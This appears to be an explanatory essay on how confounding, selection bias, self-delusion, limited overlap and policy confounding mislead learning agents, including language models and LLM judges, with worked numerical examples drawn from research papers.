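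Giving each agent its own causal model does not necessarily help. *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Briglia, 2026) summarises experiments in which each agent learned a causal model from its local data and used it to rule out risky or low-value actions. Agents learned faster and more safely in tasks that required some cooperation, but gained less in strongly cooperative ones. Briglia attributes the smaller gains to the separate models, which omit the agents' influence on each other.

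For large language models, training data can be a common cause. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, and two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how this affects judging, using questions with known answers. For each model provider or architecture, the study used the most accurate model as the judge and marked other models' answers correct when they matched the judge's. It then compared these scores with the models' true accuracy. Each judge systematically overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

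Suppose the judge gets 80 out of 100 questions right, the other model gets 60 right, and both are right on 55. Both are then wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to 10 of those, they agree on 65 questions, and the judge reports the other model's accuracy as 65 per cent instead of 60. With a million questions of the same kind, the judge would still report 65 per cent.

Adding judges reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus a shared error and an independent error. Averaging k judges divides the variance of the independent part by k and leaves the shared part unchanged. *CARE* (2026) therefore models the scores of several judges as the result of hidden factors, one for quality and others for shared confounders. It proves that its method can recover these factors under assumptions about the structure of the scores. One version treats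 the dominant pattern in the scores as quality, which suggests that it could go wrong if a shared preference, perhaps for long answers, were the stronger pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

### When similar agents seek each other out

Differences in who agents are connected to in a network can help with the reflection problem. If Ann is in touch with Bob and Bob with Carol, but Ann and Carol have no contact, Carol's characteristics can affect Ann's behaviour only through Bob. An analyst can use this to separate the effect of Bob's behaviour from that of his characteristics. The method requires a record of who is connected to whom, and it assumes that unrecorded traits did not determine the connections.

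That assumption fails under *homophily*, the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him. They may instead have become friends through a shared love of roller-coasters, which comes from the same thrill-seeking that makes them both jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing with both of them on it.

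In their graph, Ian and Joey each have a hidden trait that influences both their own behaviour and whether they become friends. A path runs from Joey's earlier behaviour through Joey's trait, the friendship and Ian's trait to Ian's later behaviour. The friendship is a *collider*, a variable that two others both influence. Similar people are more likely to become friends, so one friend's trait helps predict the other's, even though the traits of two people picked at random from the whole population are unrelated. An analyst who looks only at friends will therefore find that Joey's earlier behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour even if neither influences the other.

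Shalizi and Thomas show that this path stays open even if the analyst adjusts for Ian's own earlier behaviour, other recorded traits or a third friend. Assuming that all relationships are linear does not close it either. They discuss a study in which Aral and colleagues matched people on 46 recorded characteristics to examine how an online service spread among users of a messaging system. Any unrecorded trait that affected both friendships and adoption could still explain part of the apparent influence.

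Christakis and Fowler, who reported that obesity spreads between friends, tried to separate influence from hidden common causes by using one-sided friendships, in which one person names a friend who does not name them back. Shared surroundings should affect both people alike, so if the named friend's weight predicts the namer's better than the other way round, influence seems a likely explanation. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people with no influence, in which people tended to befriend others with a similar hidden trait but preferred to name friends near the middle of its range. The same asymmetry appeared in about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs.

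The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of their simulations, people had one of two traits and mostly had ties to others who shared it. They started with randomly assigned choices and then copied their neighbours. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, but after a while it predicted the choices well, and during one run the association changed direction. An agent that sorts partners into types could likewise mistake a local fashion for an inherent preference of the type.

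Recording every hidden trait that affects behaviour, or every one that affects who forms ties, is enough to identify influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) considers this generally impossible without a high degree of control over data collection and very rich, expensive data. As an alternative, Shalizi and Thomas mention comparing Joey, whose influence on Ian is in question, with a third person who is tied to Ian for similar reasons but presumably doesn't influence him. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than the third person's does, the difference is presumably due to influence.

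They also suggest ignoring the ties. The analyst repeatedly splits the population into random halves and tests whether the earlier behaviour of one half helps predict the later behaviour of the other. Because the analyst never selects pairs by friendship, the path through the collider stays closed. However, the test may need a lot of data to detect anything, and it fails if people's traits affect others directly. A shared event that reaches the two halves at different times could also be mistaken for influence.

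The same question arises in networks of AI agents. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) scored how masculine or feminine the agents' writing was and tested, over overlapping eight-week windows, whether agents moved towards the scores of those they followed. With both ordinary regression and instrumental variables, the estimated influence was negligible at first but clearly positive between weeks 33 and 48. The paper concludes that agents first chose similar agents to follow and later adapted to them. The instrumental-variables method uses only the differences in followed agents' scores that come from an outside source. Its estimate is free of bias from homophily only if that source has no other connection to the agent's own writing, which cannot be confirmed from the scores alone.

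### Partners who leave

A log that covers only the partners who stayed can mislead in the same way as a study that covers only friends. Suppose a learner tosses a coin to decide whether to help each of 400 new partners. Half of the partners are loyal, but the learner cannot tell which. In a later round, a loyal partner would reciprocate with probability 0.8 and any other partner with probability 0.2, whether or not the learner had helped. Help therefore has no effect on whether a partner would reciprocate, but it does affect which partners stay.

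| Partner | Helped? | At the start | Still there later | Of these, reciprocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | Yes | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Loyal | No | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Not loyal | Yes | 100 | 60 | 12 |
| Not loyal | No | 100 | 20 | 4 |

Of the 150 helped partners who stayed, 84 (56 per cent) reciprocated. Of the 100 unhelped partners who stayed, 68 (68 per cent) did. Help appears to lower reciprocation by 12 percentage points.

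At the start, half the partners in each group were loyal. Among those who stayed, 60 per cent of the helped partners and 80 per cent of the unhelped partners are loyal, because few partners stay without help unless they are loyal. Both help and loyalty influence staying, which makes it a collider, and loyalty also influences reciprocation. Loyalty did not influence whether the learner helped, so it is not a confounder as defined earlier, and the error is usually called *selection bias*. Like confounding bias, it does not shrink with more data. The coin toss doesn't prevent it, because the partners leave after the toss.

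A learner that trusted these figures would stop helping and be worse off. Of the 200 partners it helped, 84 stayed and reciprocated, compared with 68 of the 200 it did not help. Because a coin flip determined who got help, this comparison correctly measures the effect of help on whether a partner both stays and reciprocates. To make the comparison, the learner needs a list of all the partners it started with, including those who left.

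Partners can also be missing because nobody kept their records, as when a marketplace stores only completed sales. A low offer leads to a sale mainly when the seller is keen to sell, so the sellers who accepted low offers in these records are unusually keen. If keen sellers also tend to be more willing to trade again, low offers will seem to encourage repeat business. Analysts often leave out cases with missing data, but Manski points out that they are then implicitly assuming the data are missing at random.

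## Agents that mistake their own actions for evidence

So far the learner has only read records of what others did. Once it acts, its own actions join the record, and it can misread those too. A model trained on the running example's log has correctly learned that help is a sign that the partner has time to spare. If the learner now helps and feeds that action back into the model, the model infers that the partner has time, although the learner helped without knowing whether the partner did. This is *self-delusion*, an agent's error of treating an action it chose itself as evidence about hidden facts. Any agent built by imitation can make this error, including a language model trained to continue human text.

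### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit the prize's location, θ.

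The model predicts well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct every time.

Now the model chooses a box in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it samples from its own prediction of what the expert would do. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice as evidence, as it did the expert's, it will assign probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would do the same for box 2 if it had picked that one, but half the time the box it picks will contain a frog instead of the prize.

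Write a for the box opened and o for its contents. The two ways of updating the belief about θ are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

with each sum running over the possible locations θ′. They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were at θ. This factor is what makes the expert's choice informative. Before the box is open there is no o, so its factor is absent from both formulas. Conditioning on box 1 then gives 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1. Without P(a | θ), the belief stays at one half, and so does the predicted chance of a prize.

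If the box turns out to hold a frog, the second formula correctly gives the other box as the prize's location. The first formula gives zero divided by zero, because the expert never opens a box with a frog in it.

The factor drops out because do(a) cuts the action off from its usual causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the example of a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. A running sprinkler is normally a clue to the season, but not for the person who has just switched it on.

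To drop the right factor, the agent must know what causes what. If someone placed the prize after the choice, in whichever box the agent had picked, the choice really would determine the location. If the agent sees the location before choosing, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same answer, because the action adds no information about the location.

### Confidence that grows with every action

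When the hidden fact stays the same for many rounds, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm chooses it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that knows these probabilities, but not which arm is best, plays 20 rounds by sampling from its prediction of the expert's next choice.

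When the model pulls an arm, a payout should triple (0.75/0.25) the odds that this arm, rather than another particular arm, is the best one, and a failure should cut those odds to a third. If the model also treats its own pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it, it multiplies the odds by a further 0.6/0.1 = 6.

| Result of the pull | Odds when the pull counts as evidence | Odds when the pull is an intervention |
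|---|---|---|
| Payout | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| No payout | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

So a self-deluded model grows more confident in an arm even when the arm fails to pay.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each method. When the model counted its pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms, and in all three runs it chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds. Six runs are enough to illustrate the mechanism, but too few to show how often either method succeeds.

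Partners can produce the same spiral. Suppose that the partner in the running example either has time for a whole session or has none, and that the learner imitates the logged agent. If the learner counts its own help as evidence, it multiplies the odds that the partner has time by 0.8/0.2 = 4 each time it helps. When the partner fails to reciprocate, the learner correctly multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Together, the two updates multiply the odds by 1.5, so the learner becomes more confident that its partner has time whenever it helps and gets nothing back. After five such rounds, starting from even odds, it puts the odds at about 7.6 to 1 in favour, when the correct odds are about 135 to 1 against.

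In a conversation, a language model's earlier sentences correspond to the pulls. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. Its first answer is still in the text it is continuing, and it treats that answer as evidence about the menu, as if someone who knew the menu had written it.

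### Why complete recordings would not help, and a teacher would

The error remains even when the data has no gaps. Suppose the expert with the two boxes, instead of always choosing correctly, opens the wrong box one time in ten. A large dataset then contains every possible sequence: box 1 with a prize (45 per cent of games), box 1 with a frog (5 per cent), and the same for box 2. In this dataset, 90 per cent of the games that begin with box 1 end with a prize, but an agent that doesn't know where the prize is has only a 50 per cent chance of finding it in box 1.

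Longer games add a practical obstacle. One could train the agent by stepping through a recorded game and letting it choose its own action at each point, but once it departs from the recording, the rest no longer shows what would have followed. Ortega and colleagues consider switching to another recorded game in which the expert took the agent's action. But the hidden fact may have been different in that game, and may be why the expert acted differently. They conclude that the difficulty is "not a problem of data sparsity" and that the agent needs assumptions about the confounder. They wrote that how to build such assumptions into this kind of training was an open problem.

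The problem becomes tractable if the expert is available during training. In the scheme that Ortega and colleagues call *counterfactual teaching*, the expert knows the hidden fact and the agent does not. At each step:

1. The agent assigns a probability to each action the expert might take next.
2. It samples an action from those probabilities and takes it.
3. The expert reveals what it would have done in the same situation.
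4. The agent incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's answer.
5. The game continues from the agent's own action, and the expert's answer plays no further part in it.

Suppose the agent may open a second box. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, the expert answers "box 2", and the agent learns to switch. If it opens box 1 but cannot see inside, the expert answers "box 1" in half the games and "box 2" in the other half, so the agent learns that having opened box 1 is no reason to prefer it. Across the training games, the agent's past actions carry no information about the hidden fact beyond what its observations already provide. Its predictions therefore converge on the quantity it needs, P(next action | do(past actions), past observations).

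In DAgger, an older imitation method, an expert also labels situations that the learner has reached by itself. This is meant to reduce mistakes in situations that the expert's recordings rarely cover, so a learner that predicts the expert perfectly has little need of it. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert acts on facts hidden from the learner, the bias remains however flexible the model is and however much data it has, so the learner needs the expert's labels for the situations it reaches.

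### Hidden observations and hidden policies

Experts to answer questions throughout training are expensive, and often nobody who knows the hidden fact can be found. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study what happens if the agent learns from the consequences of its own actions instead. They also identify a second error with a similar structure.

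Their example of self-delusion is a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before rises, sells before falls, and always makes a profit. A model trained on the trades without the trader's information learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. When it trades by itself, it predicts a profit whatever it does. They also describe a language model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and the model may then treat Maxwell's authorship as established.

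The second error concerns the agent's future. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. A game that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes later, and every other game loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Out of eight typical games, four start with a diamond, and one of those wins. The other four start with a heart, and two of those win. A third of the winning games therefore start with a diamond and two thirds with a heart.

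When asked to play as a winner would, this model opens with a diamond only a third of the time. If it did open with a diamond, it would play two more and win, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. Its chance of winning is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, but would be 1 if it always opened with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which the agent chooses its current action as if a less competent player would make the later moves. An agent with this fault may avoid any plan that needs several good moves in a row, such as building trust with a partner.

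Both errors arise because a hidden variable influenced the recorded actions. In self-delusion, the hidden variable is an observation the expert made, and the agent acts as though it had made that observation too. In predictor-policy incoherence, it is the policy of whoever was playing, and the agent treats a first move as evidence of how well "the player" will continue. Both errors can occur even when the model has learned its training data well. In the card game, for example, the figures of one-third and two-thirds are exactly right for the players in the training data.

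### Retraining on the agent's own actions

Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining on the agent's own actions removes self-delusion. In the notation of the running example, where u is the hidden fact and y the outcome, a model trained on the expert's data learns

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u) × P(a | u) / P(a).

The last fraction measures how much more often the expert took action a when the hidden fact was u. An agent that cannot see u takes action a equally often whatever u is, so the fraction is 1 in data from its own play. This leaves the familiar formula for P(y | do(a)). In the running example, a learner that tries both actions and trains only on its own rounds would find reciprocation rates of 0.45 with help and 0.55 without.

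The proof requires that the hidden fact be drawn independently of the agent's action and that the outcome come from the real environment. The agent does not need to see the hidden fact. Retraining an agent on its own output without outside feedback fails the second requirement and can make matters worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model will only confirm its own delusions if its text is simply added to the corpus for its next round of training.

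Mixing old and new data can also preserve the error. Suppose the learner helps in half of its own rounds, then pools all its rounds with an equal number from the original log. The pooled rates are (0.60 + 0.45)/2 = 0.525 after help and (0.40 + 0.55)/2 = 0.475 without it, so help still appears to raise reciprocation by 0.05. To avoid this, the learner must keep track of who chose each action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action and its intervened version as different symbols.

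Predictor-policy incoherence takes longer to remove. Douglas and colleagues prove that an agent converges to an optimal policy if it repeatedly plays and then imitates only the games it won. The theorem covers win-or-lose games of fixed length with finitely many states and actions, and it requires an initial policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. In the card game, each repetition doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on.

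They tested both results on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In the first experiment, the model had to set 15 switches to open a padlock. The correct setting was the same in every game for ten switches and changed from game to game for the other five. The experts in the training data always knew the full code. After learning from them, the model tended to predict that the lock was open as soon as it had flipped the last few switches. The gap between its predictions and the true probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 1.39. Retraining on its own attempts, labelled with their actual results, reduced this to 0.18, so the model became much better at judging whether the lock was open. Its success rate in opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time, so the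 experts' recordings still helped considerably.

The second experiment used a version of the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that generates actions given a desired result. It learned from all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, then played to win against a random opponent. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. After two rounds of retraining on 10,000 of its own games, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. However, its measured incoherence did not clearly fall, going from 4.5 to 4.6 when it moved first and from 6.1 to 5.7 when it moved second. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but the better scores are only weak evidence that the model had become more coherent.

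Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on its own answers, using people's judgements of them. Douglas and colleagues suggest that it may improve capabilities partly by reducing these two errors. They did not test a full-scale language model, and they left the effect of such training on incoherence to future work. Their proof indicates that the effect should depend on whether raters check the facts. A rater who looks up who wrote the paper supplies the missing feedback about "Maxwell", but one who judges only whether the answer sounds right does not. Researchers could test the effect directly by placing a false claim among a model's own earlier sentences and measuring, before and after the training, how much this raises the model's confidence in the claim.

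### When observations reveal the hidden fact

Self-delusion matters little if the agent's observations already show which task it is facing. Ortega and colleagues expect this in many domains, because rich observations often identify the task. Suppose the partner in the running example sends a message that it is busy, making the odds 99 to 1 against its having time. A learner that wrongly counts its own act of help as evidence that the partner has time changes the odds to 99 to 4. It then forecasts reciprocation after help with probability 0.22 instead of the correct 0.21. Without the message, the same mistake gives 0.60 instead of 0.45.

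However, one clear observation may not protect the agent for long. If the learner keeps helping and the partner never reciprocates, the mistaken factor of 1.5 per round pushes the odds back above 1:1 after 12 rounds. The outcome depends on how much the agent observes for each action it takes. The agent can therefore reliably infer a lasting hidden fact from a history of interaction only if it accounts correctly for its own actions in that history.

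### When the partner is a copy

So far, we have assumed that the agent's choice and the hidden fact have no common cause. This may be false if the hidden fact is the partner's next action and the partner runs the same program as the agent. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the agent's payoffs are as follows.

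| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The agent's choice does not affect its twin's, so the agent should compare the payoffs within each column. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating in both columns. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If the agent cooperates, its twin has almost certainly cooperated too, and the payoff is 2, whereas if it defects, the payoff is 1. A defender of the causal view can agree that cooperating twins do better than defecting ones, but will reply that neither twin can make the other cooperate by cooperating.

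Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a theory of learning on the evidential view in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, including itself, and updates them on both its actions and its observations. They accept that do(a) is correct for an agent outside the system it models. In their view, an agent that is part of the world should not treat its choice as an outside intervention, because this discards evidence about agents that resemble it. Agents can resemble each other because developers built them from the same base model, or because they independently found the same solution to a task.

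One of their examples shows how an agent might come to rely on this evidence. Two copies play the dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each gives that possibility some initial probability. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 if the partner is unrelated, whatever the partner does, and raises it by 1 if the partner is a copy. The agent should therefore cooperate once the probability of a copy exceeds one half. Suppose this probability starts at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an unrelated partner would have had an even chance of matching each of the agent's moves so far, so that each match doubles the odds. The two agents defect for four rounds, which brings the odds to 16 to 9, and cooperate from then on.

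If the agents start with too low a probability that they are identical, they defect for ever. Meulemans and colleagues favour a high initial probability because a world with two identical agents takes less information to describe than a world with two different ones. This argument concerns the agents' starting beliefs, and an agent that starts with a lower probability can observe the same rounds and keep defecting.

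This reasoning uses the same formula as self-delusion, but the factor P(a | θ) differs. With the two boxes, the model based this factor on the expert's habits, although an agent that did not know the prize's location made the choice. Such an agent opens box 1 equally often wherever the prize is, so the correct factor is the same for every θ and cancels. When the partner is a copy of the agent, θ is the partner's coming move. The agent's own tendency to cooperate varies with θ because one program produces both moves, so leaving out the factor would make the agent's prediction worse. Someone who takes the causal view can accept this prediction and dispute only whether it is a reason to cooperate.

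Most real partners fall between an unrelated expert and an exact copy. Two assistants built on the same language model may choose alike in some situations and differently in others, depending on their instructions and later training. A sequence model that conditions on everything will use whatever connection its training data contained, which may be the connection between an informed expert and the facts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions become accurate if the agents initially give some probability to the true world, which includes the agents themselves. The ideal agents that satisfy this condition cannot be computed, and practical approximations will probably violate it.

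Agents that resemble each other can also learn to cooperate for purely causal reasons, since in a repeated game each move affects what the partner does later. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In one version, the model predicted its own actions as well as its partner's, favoured the actions it predicted would earn the most reward, and then retrained on the resulting games. Half of its games were against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. The learners came to cooperate, which Weis and colleagues attribute to each learner adapting during a game. Its partner learns to exploit that adaptation by pushing it towards cooperation, and when both learners do this, both cooperate more.

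Learners trained with a standard method that does not predict their own actions also cooperated. But the learners ended up defecting when the experimenters told them at the start of each game what kind of partner they faced. Knowing that the partner was another learner was evidently not enough to make them cooperate.

An agent that reasons evidentially may also believe that departing from its usual behaviour would itself be a sign that it lives in a bad world, such as one in which its partner punishes every change. It then never departs, so it never finds out whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs of this kind makes that policy look like the best choice.

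## Partners seen only under the agent's own behaviour

An agent that always behaves the same way sees only how its partner responds to that behaviour. Suppose an agent buys repeatedly from one seller and makes either a low or a high offer in each round. The seller is either eager or reluctant. Both types accept a low offer with probability 0.4, but an eager seller accepts a high offer with probability 0.9 and a reluctant one with probability 0.5.

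If the agent makes only low offers, it never learns which type of partner it faces. Both types respond to these offers the same way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 in every round, as it was for the two worlds with the same log.

A high offer does carry information. If the seller accepts it, the odds of the eager type rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and if the seller refuses, they fall by a factor of 5. With an eager seller, each high offer therefore adds an average of

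0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368

to the natural logarithm of the odds, a unit called the nat. If 5 per cent of the offers are high, the agent gains about 0.018 nats a round. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the agent reaches them in about 163 rounds on average, with only eight or so high offers.

### Missing responses and misleading ones

This problem differs from confounding. The agent knew nothing about the seller's type when it chose its offers, so the 40 per cent acceptance rate it sees correctly estimates what low offers achieve. But the agent has no data on high offers. Statisticians say the data lack *overlap*, or positivity, which requires every action to have some chance of occurring in every situation the conclusion is meant to cover.

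The two problems can occur together. Suppose half of all sellers are eager and half are reluctant, and a log comes from a buyer who can tell them apart. This buyer makes high offers only to eager sellers and low offers only to reluctant ones. In the log, sellers accept 90 per cent of high offers. A learner that cannot tell the types apart and makes high offers to everyone will find that only 70 per cent accept, and this 20-point difference is confounding bias.

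Recording each seller's type would expose the bias, but the learner still couldn't tell how reluctant sellers respond to high offers, because none of them ever received one. The more closely an agent matches its actions to its partners, the less evidence its log contains about how those partners would respond to other actions. In the running example, recording the partner's spare time was enough because the logged agent sometimes helped busy partners and sometimes didn't help free ones.

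### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

An agent's beliefs may give it a good reason never to try the other offer. Suppose the goods are worth 10 more to the buyer than the low price and 6 more than the high price. A low offer earns 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. A high offer earns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 from an eager seller and 0.5 × 6 = 3 from a reluctant one. A buyer that thinks the seller is eager with probability 0.3 expects 3.72 from a high offer, so it keeps making low ones. If the seller is in fact eager, the buyer forgoes an average of 1.4 per round, and nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs.

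*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) named this kind of situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone deviated. Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, requires beliefs about deviations to be correct too.

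Errors about untried actions last longer when they discourage the agent from trying those actions. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, describe a ruler who wrongly expects permanently high taxes to raise revenue. The ruler tries them, the peasants stop planting, and the mistake becomes obvious. If a ruler wrongly believes that a good policy would fail, nobody tries it and no evidence against the belief appears.

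Occasional departures from the usual behaviour may not correct the false belief and can even support it. In another of their examples, two countries each grant monopolies to a foreign investor. If one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other. If both stopped, the investor would stay in both, and total welfare per country would rise from 3 to 4. An agency that has only seen single countries stop will conclude that monopolies are necessary. Similarly, when an agent has several partners who compare their terms, testing a change on one of them may reveal little about what would happen if the agent made it for all of them.

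The agency could instead find its mistake by reasoning, if it knew what the investor stood to gain in each case. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) narrows the concept of self-confirming equilibrium by letting players use information about their opponents' payoffs. In the offer example, a buyer that knew the seller's costs could likewise predict the response to a high offer without making one, but it would have to learn those costs from something other than its record of low offers.

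Laboratory games suggest that such errors are expensive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who rejects a low offer knows how much money they are giving up, but a proposer who could have earned more with a different offer can find that out only by trying it. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers unknowingly lost three to five times as much as responders knowingly gave up. However, subjects typically played only about ten rounds, so they had little time to experiment.

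### When other people's choices stop being informative

An agent that learns by watching others can also stop getting useful evidence, because their choices depend on what everyone already believes. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, study people who choose one after another, each with some private information and a view of all the earlier choices. They show that beliefs may settle at a point where no one can draw a decisive lesson from those choices, which they call *confounded learning*.

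In an example used to teach the paper, 70 per cent of drivers are going to Houston and the rest to Dallas. There are two possible states of the world. In state H, the high road is right for Houston and the low road for Dallas, and in state L it is the other way round. Drivers see which road earlier drivers took but not where they were going. Suppose that, at some shared belief about the state, drivers would choose the high road at these rates:

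| Drivers | Share of all drivers | Take the high road in state H | Take the high road in state L |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Houston | 70% | 90% | 81% |
| To Dallas | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| All | 100% | 72% | 72% |

In state H, private information leads more Houston drivers and fewer Dallas drivers to take the high road than in the other state. The two differences cancel, so an observer sees 72 per cent of drivers on the high road in either state. The shared belief therefore does not change, and later drivers keep choosing at the same rates for ever.

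In general, learning stops at a shared belief where every observable choice is equally likely in both states. This can happen only if some people have opposed preferences. It would take a coincidence when there are more than two possible choices and private information can be arbitrarily strong, but much less of one with two choices and two opposed groups. Smith and Sørensen show that such a belief is usually stable, so a population whose belief comes near it may converge to it. Recording drivers' destinations would restore learning, because 90 per cent of Houston drivers take the high road in one state and 81 per cent in the other.

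In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) study how people learn when they see others' results but not their choices. For example, a parent may know how many children in the neighbourhood fell ill but not how many were vaccinated. A moderate number of cases could mean a mild disease and few vaccinations, or a highly infectious disease and many vaccinations. They prove that learning fails from some starting belief if and only if there is a shared belief at which each outcome is equally likely in both states of the world.

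Accurate private information makes this failure more likely. If parents have little information of their own, they mostly act on what everyone knows, so an observer can work out who vaccinated and interpret the number of cases. If each parent has a good private source, the observer cannot predict their choices. This suggests that a learning agent could find well-informed partners harder to learn from if it sees only their results.

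### Controlling for the wrong variables

The drivers and parents in these models draw correct conclusions from what they see, whereas Spiegler's *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2025) considers people who mistake correlation for causation and whose choices then change the data that later people use. In his main example, parents wonder whether chess improves their children's mathematics. Chess has no effect, but children like it if and only if they are good at mathematics. At first, only children who like chess play it, so playing chess is perfectly correlated with being good at mathematics.

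Let γ be the share of children who like chess and θ the cost of making a child play against its wishes, where being good at mathematics is worth 1. Parents who believe the correlation make every child play, at an average cost of θ(1 − γ). But as more children who are bad at mathematics take up chess, the correlation weakens. If parents make a share α of the unwilling children play, the apparent benefit of chess is

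γ / (γ + (1 − γ)α).

When θ is greater than γ, behaviour settles where this equals θ, because parents are then indifferent. With γ = 0.2 and θ = 0.5, that happens at α = 0.25. The average loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.10, compared with 0.40 if every unwilling child had to play. In general, the equilibrium loss in this example is at most γ(1 − γ), which is never more than a quarter.

The same bound holds when some parents control for other variables, such as their own education, provided that two conditions are met. First, these variables must be related to mathematical ability only through the child's liking for chess. Second, the parents' sets of controls must be nested, meaning that of any two sets, one contains the other. If only the first condition holds, the bound rises to the larger of γ and 1 − γ. Spiegler also constructs cases in which neither condition holds and everyone chooses wrongly.

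The nesting matters because each group's choices can confound the data for the others. Suppose some firms follow financial analysts, who control only for financial conditions, and others follow technical analysts, who control only for technical ones. The firms are considering a costly decision that has no effect on profits. Both conditions do affect profits, and each group's decision depends on the condition it watches. Each group of analysts then sees an unexplained correlation between the decision and profits, created by the firms that follow the other group. If the technical analysts stopped controlling for anything, neither group would make a mistake in equilibrium.

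Spiegler's result is somewhat reassuring for a population of learning agents that share a log, since acting on a false belief can weaken the evidence for it. But his bounds apply to the steady state and do not limit losses before the population reaches it. He also assumes that people occasionally choose at random. If all the agents took the same action every time, the overlap problem would remain.

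### Habits that depend on the agent's usual route

Successful behaviour can create a misleading correlation, whereas mistaken behaviour weakens one in the chess example. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding*, in which an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) makes two otherwise unrelated things correlate.

In their example, an agent in a maze sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later go to the goal of that colour, so it should remember the signal. But once it has learned to take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, it can tell from its location alone which goal is correct, and can forget the signal without losing any reward. Under this policy, arriving at the green goal always earns +1. If something else had put the agent there, it could earn either +1 or −1. A summary of the agent's situation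 is defined as policy-confounded if, as here, the reward or next state it predicts changes when an intervention sets the variables in the summary.

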